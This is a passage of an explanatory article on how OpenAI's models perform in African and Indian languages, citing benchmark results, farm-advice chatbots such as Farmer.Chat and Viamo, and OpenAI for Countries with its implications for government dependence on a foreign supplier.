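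GPT-4.1, from 2025, did better still on a different set of tasks. Azime and colleagues report that it averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. The gap varied widely by task. GPT-4.1 recognised what a user wanted almost as well in African languages (84.4) as in English (87.8), but its mathematics score fell from 82.4 in English to 59.9 in African languages. A farmer might find that a chatbot understood a question about fertiliser but got the quantity wrong.

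Progress with GPT-5 was harder to see. OpenAI described the model as generally on par with its predecessors on a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 13 languages. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* found that the version that reasons before answering was marginally better than the earlier o3 in Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in several European languages. The small change may reflect the test more than the model, because the best models already score near the top on tests of this kind.

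Differences between models are easier to see on harder tasks, such as the test in *AfriSUD* (2026), which covered the grammar of nine African languages. Models saw one worked example and then had to identify which word each word in a sentence depended on. GPT-5.2 was right 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o 46.1%. Few users need a chatbot to parse sentences, but the result suggests that OpenAI's models kept improving in African languages after GPT-4o. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

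OpenAI built its own test for India. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life, which 261 local experts wrote in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. This addresses the Ghanaian question more directly than a translated exam does, because it tests whether a model knows the place as well as the language. OpenAI said its models had improved significantly over time but still had substantial room to improve. It kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so a low score does not mean that a model would do badly on ordinary Indian questions. The scores also can't be used to rank languages, since each language has different questions.

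### From farm advice to data centres

OpenAI had a more direct answer to the Ghanaian question by September 2024. Slides from an OpenAI talk that month list Pragya Misra, its policy head in India, as the contact and describe a chatbot called Farmer.Chat. Digital Green, a development organisation, was working with India's agriculture ministry to bring the chatbot to a network of more than 400,000 advisers who visit farmers. Digital Green gives it information specific to the farmers' circumstances, so the advice does not have to come from what the model learned from the web.

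According to early estimates in the slides, the tool could cut the cost of advice from $35 per farmer to 35 cents. It also raises farmers' incomes, according to the slides, but they give no figure. Viamo, another project in the same talk, suits the people the Nepali questioner had in mind. It was operating in Zambia and Nigeria, and it lets callers ask an OpenAI model questions over an ordinary phone line, without internet access or the ability to read.

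OpenAI for Countries, which the company launched in May 2025 and George Osborne now leads, works on a much larger scale. At the launch, OpenAI offered governments help building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and needs, and a fund for local start-ups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. The United Arab Emirates became the first partner that month. The plan was for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and for the Emirates to also invest in American sites.

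Few lower-income countries could make that trade. India has different leverage because it is ChatGPT's second-largest market and about a billion of its people do not use English as their main language. OpenAI gave both facts as reasons for starting its cultural tests there. Ghana has neither the Emirates' money nor India's population, so it would probably have to offer data or rely on OpenAI to act without a commercial reason.

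Governments that can get a partnership have good reason to want one. A domestic data centre can keep sensitive records inside the country, and a signed agreement gives officials someone to call when the model fails in their language. For many governments, the realistic alternative is that their citizens use the same American product anyway, without any say in how it develops.

The objection is that the country's schools, clinics and public offices come to depend on a foreign supplier. Hairston presented OpenAI's ability to cut off access by country as a safety measure, but a ministry that had rebuilt its services around ChatGPT would see it as a risk. Putting the servers in the country only partly solves this, because OpenAI still owns the model and decides when to update or withdraw it.

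A government can limit the risk by keeping its language data open and its contracts short, so that it can switch when another model does better. The rankings for Irish, for example, have changed. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* reported in 2026 that two of Google's Gemini models led in Irish and that GPT-5 had slipped down the rankings. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, had entered the top five and was the best of the open models, which a country can run on its own machines.
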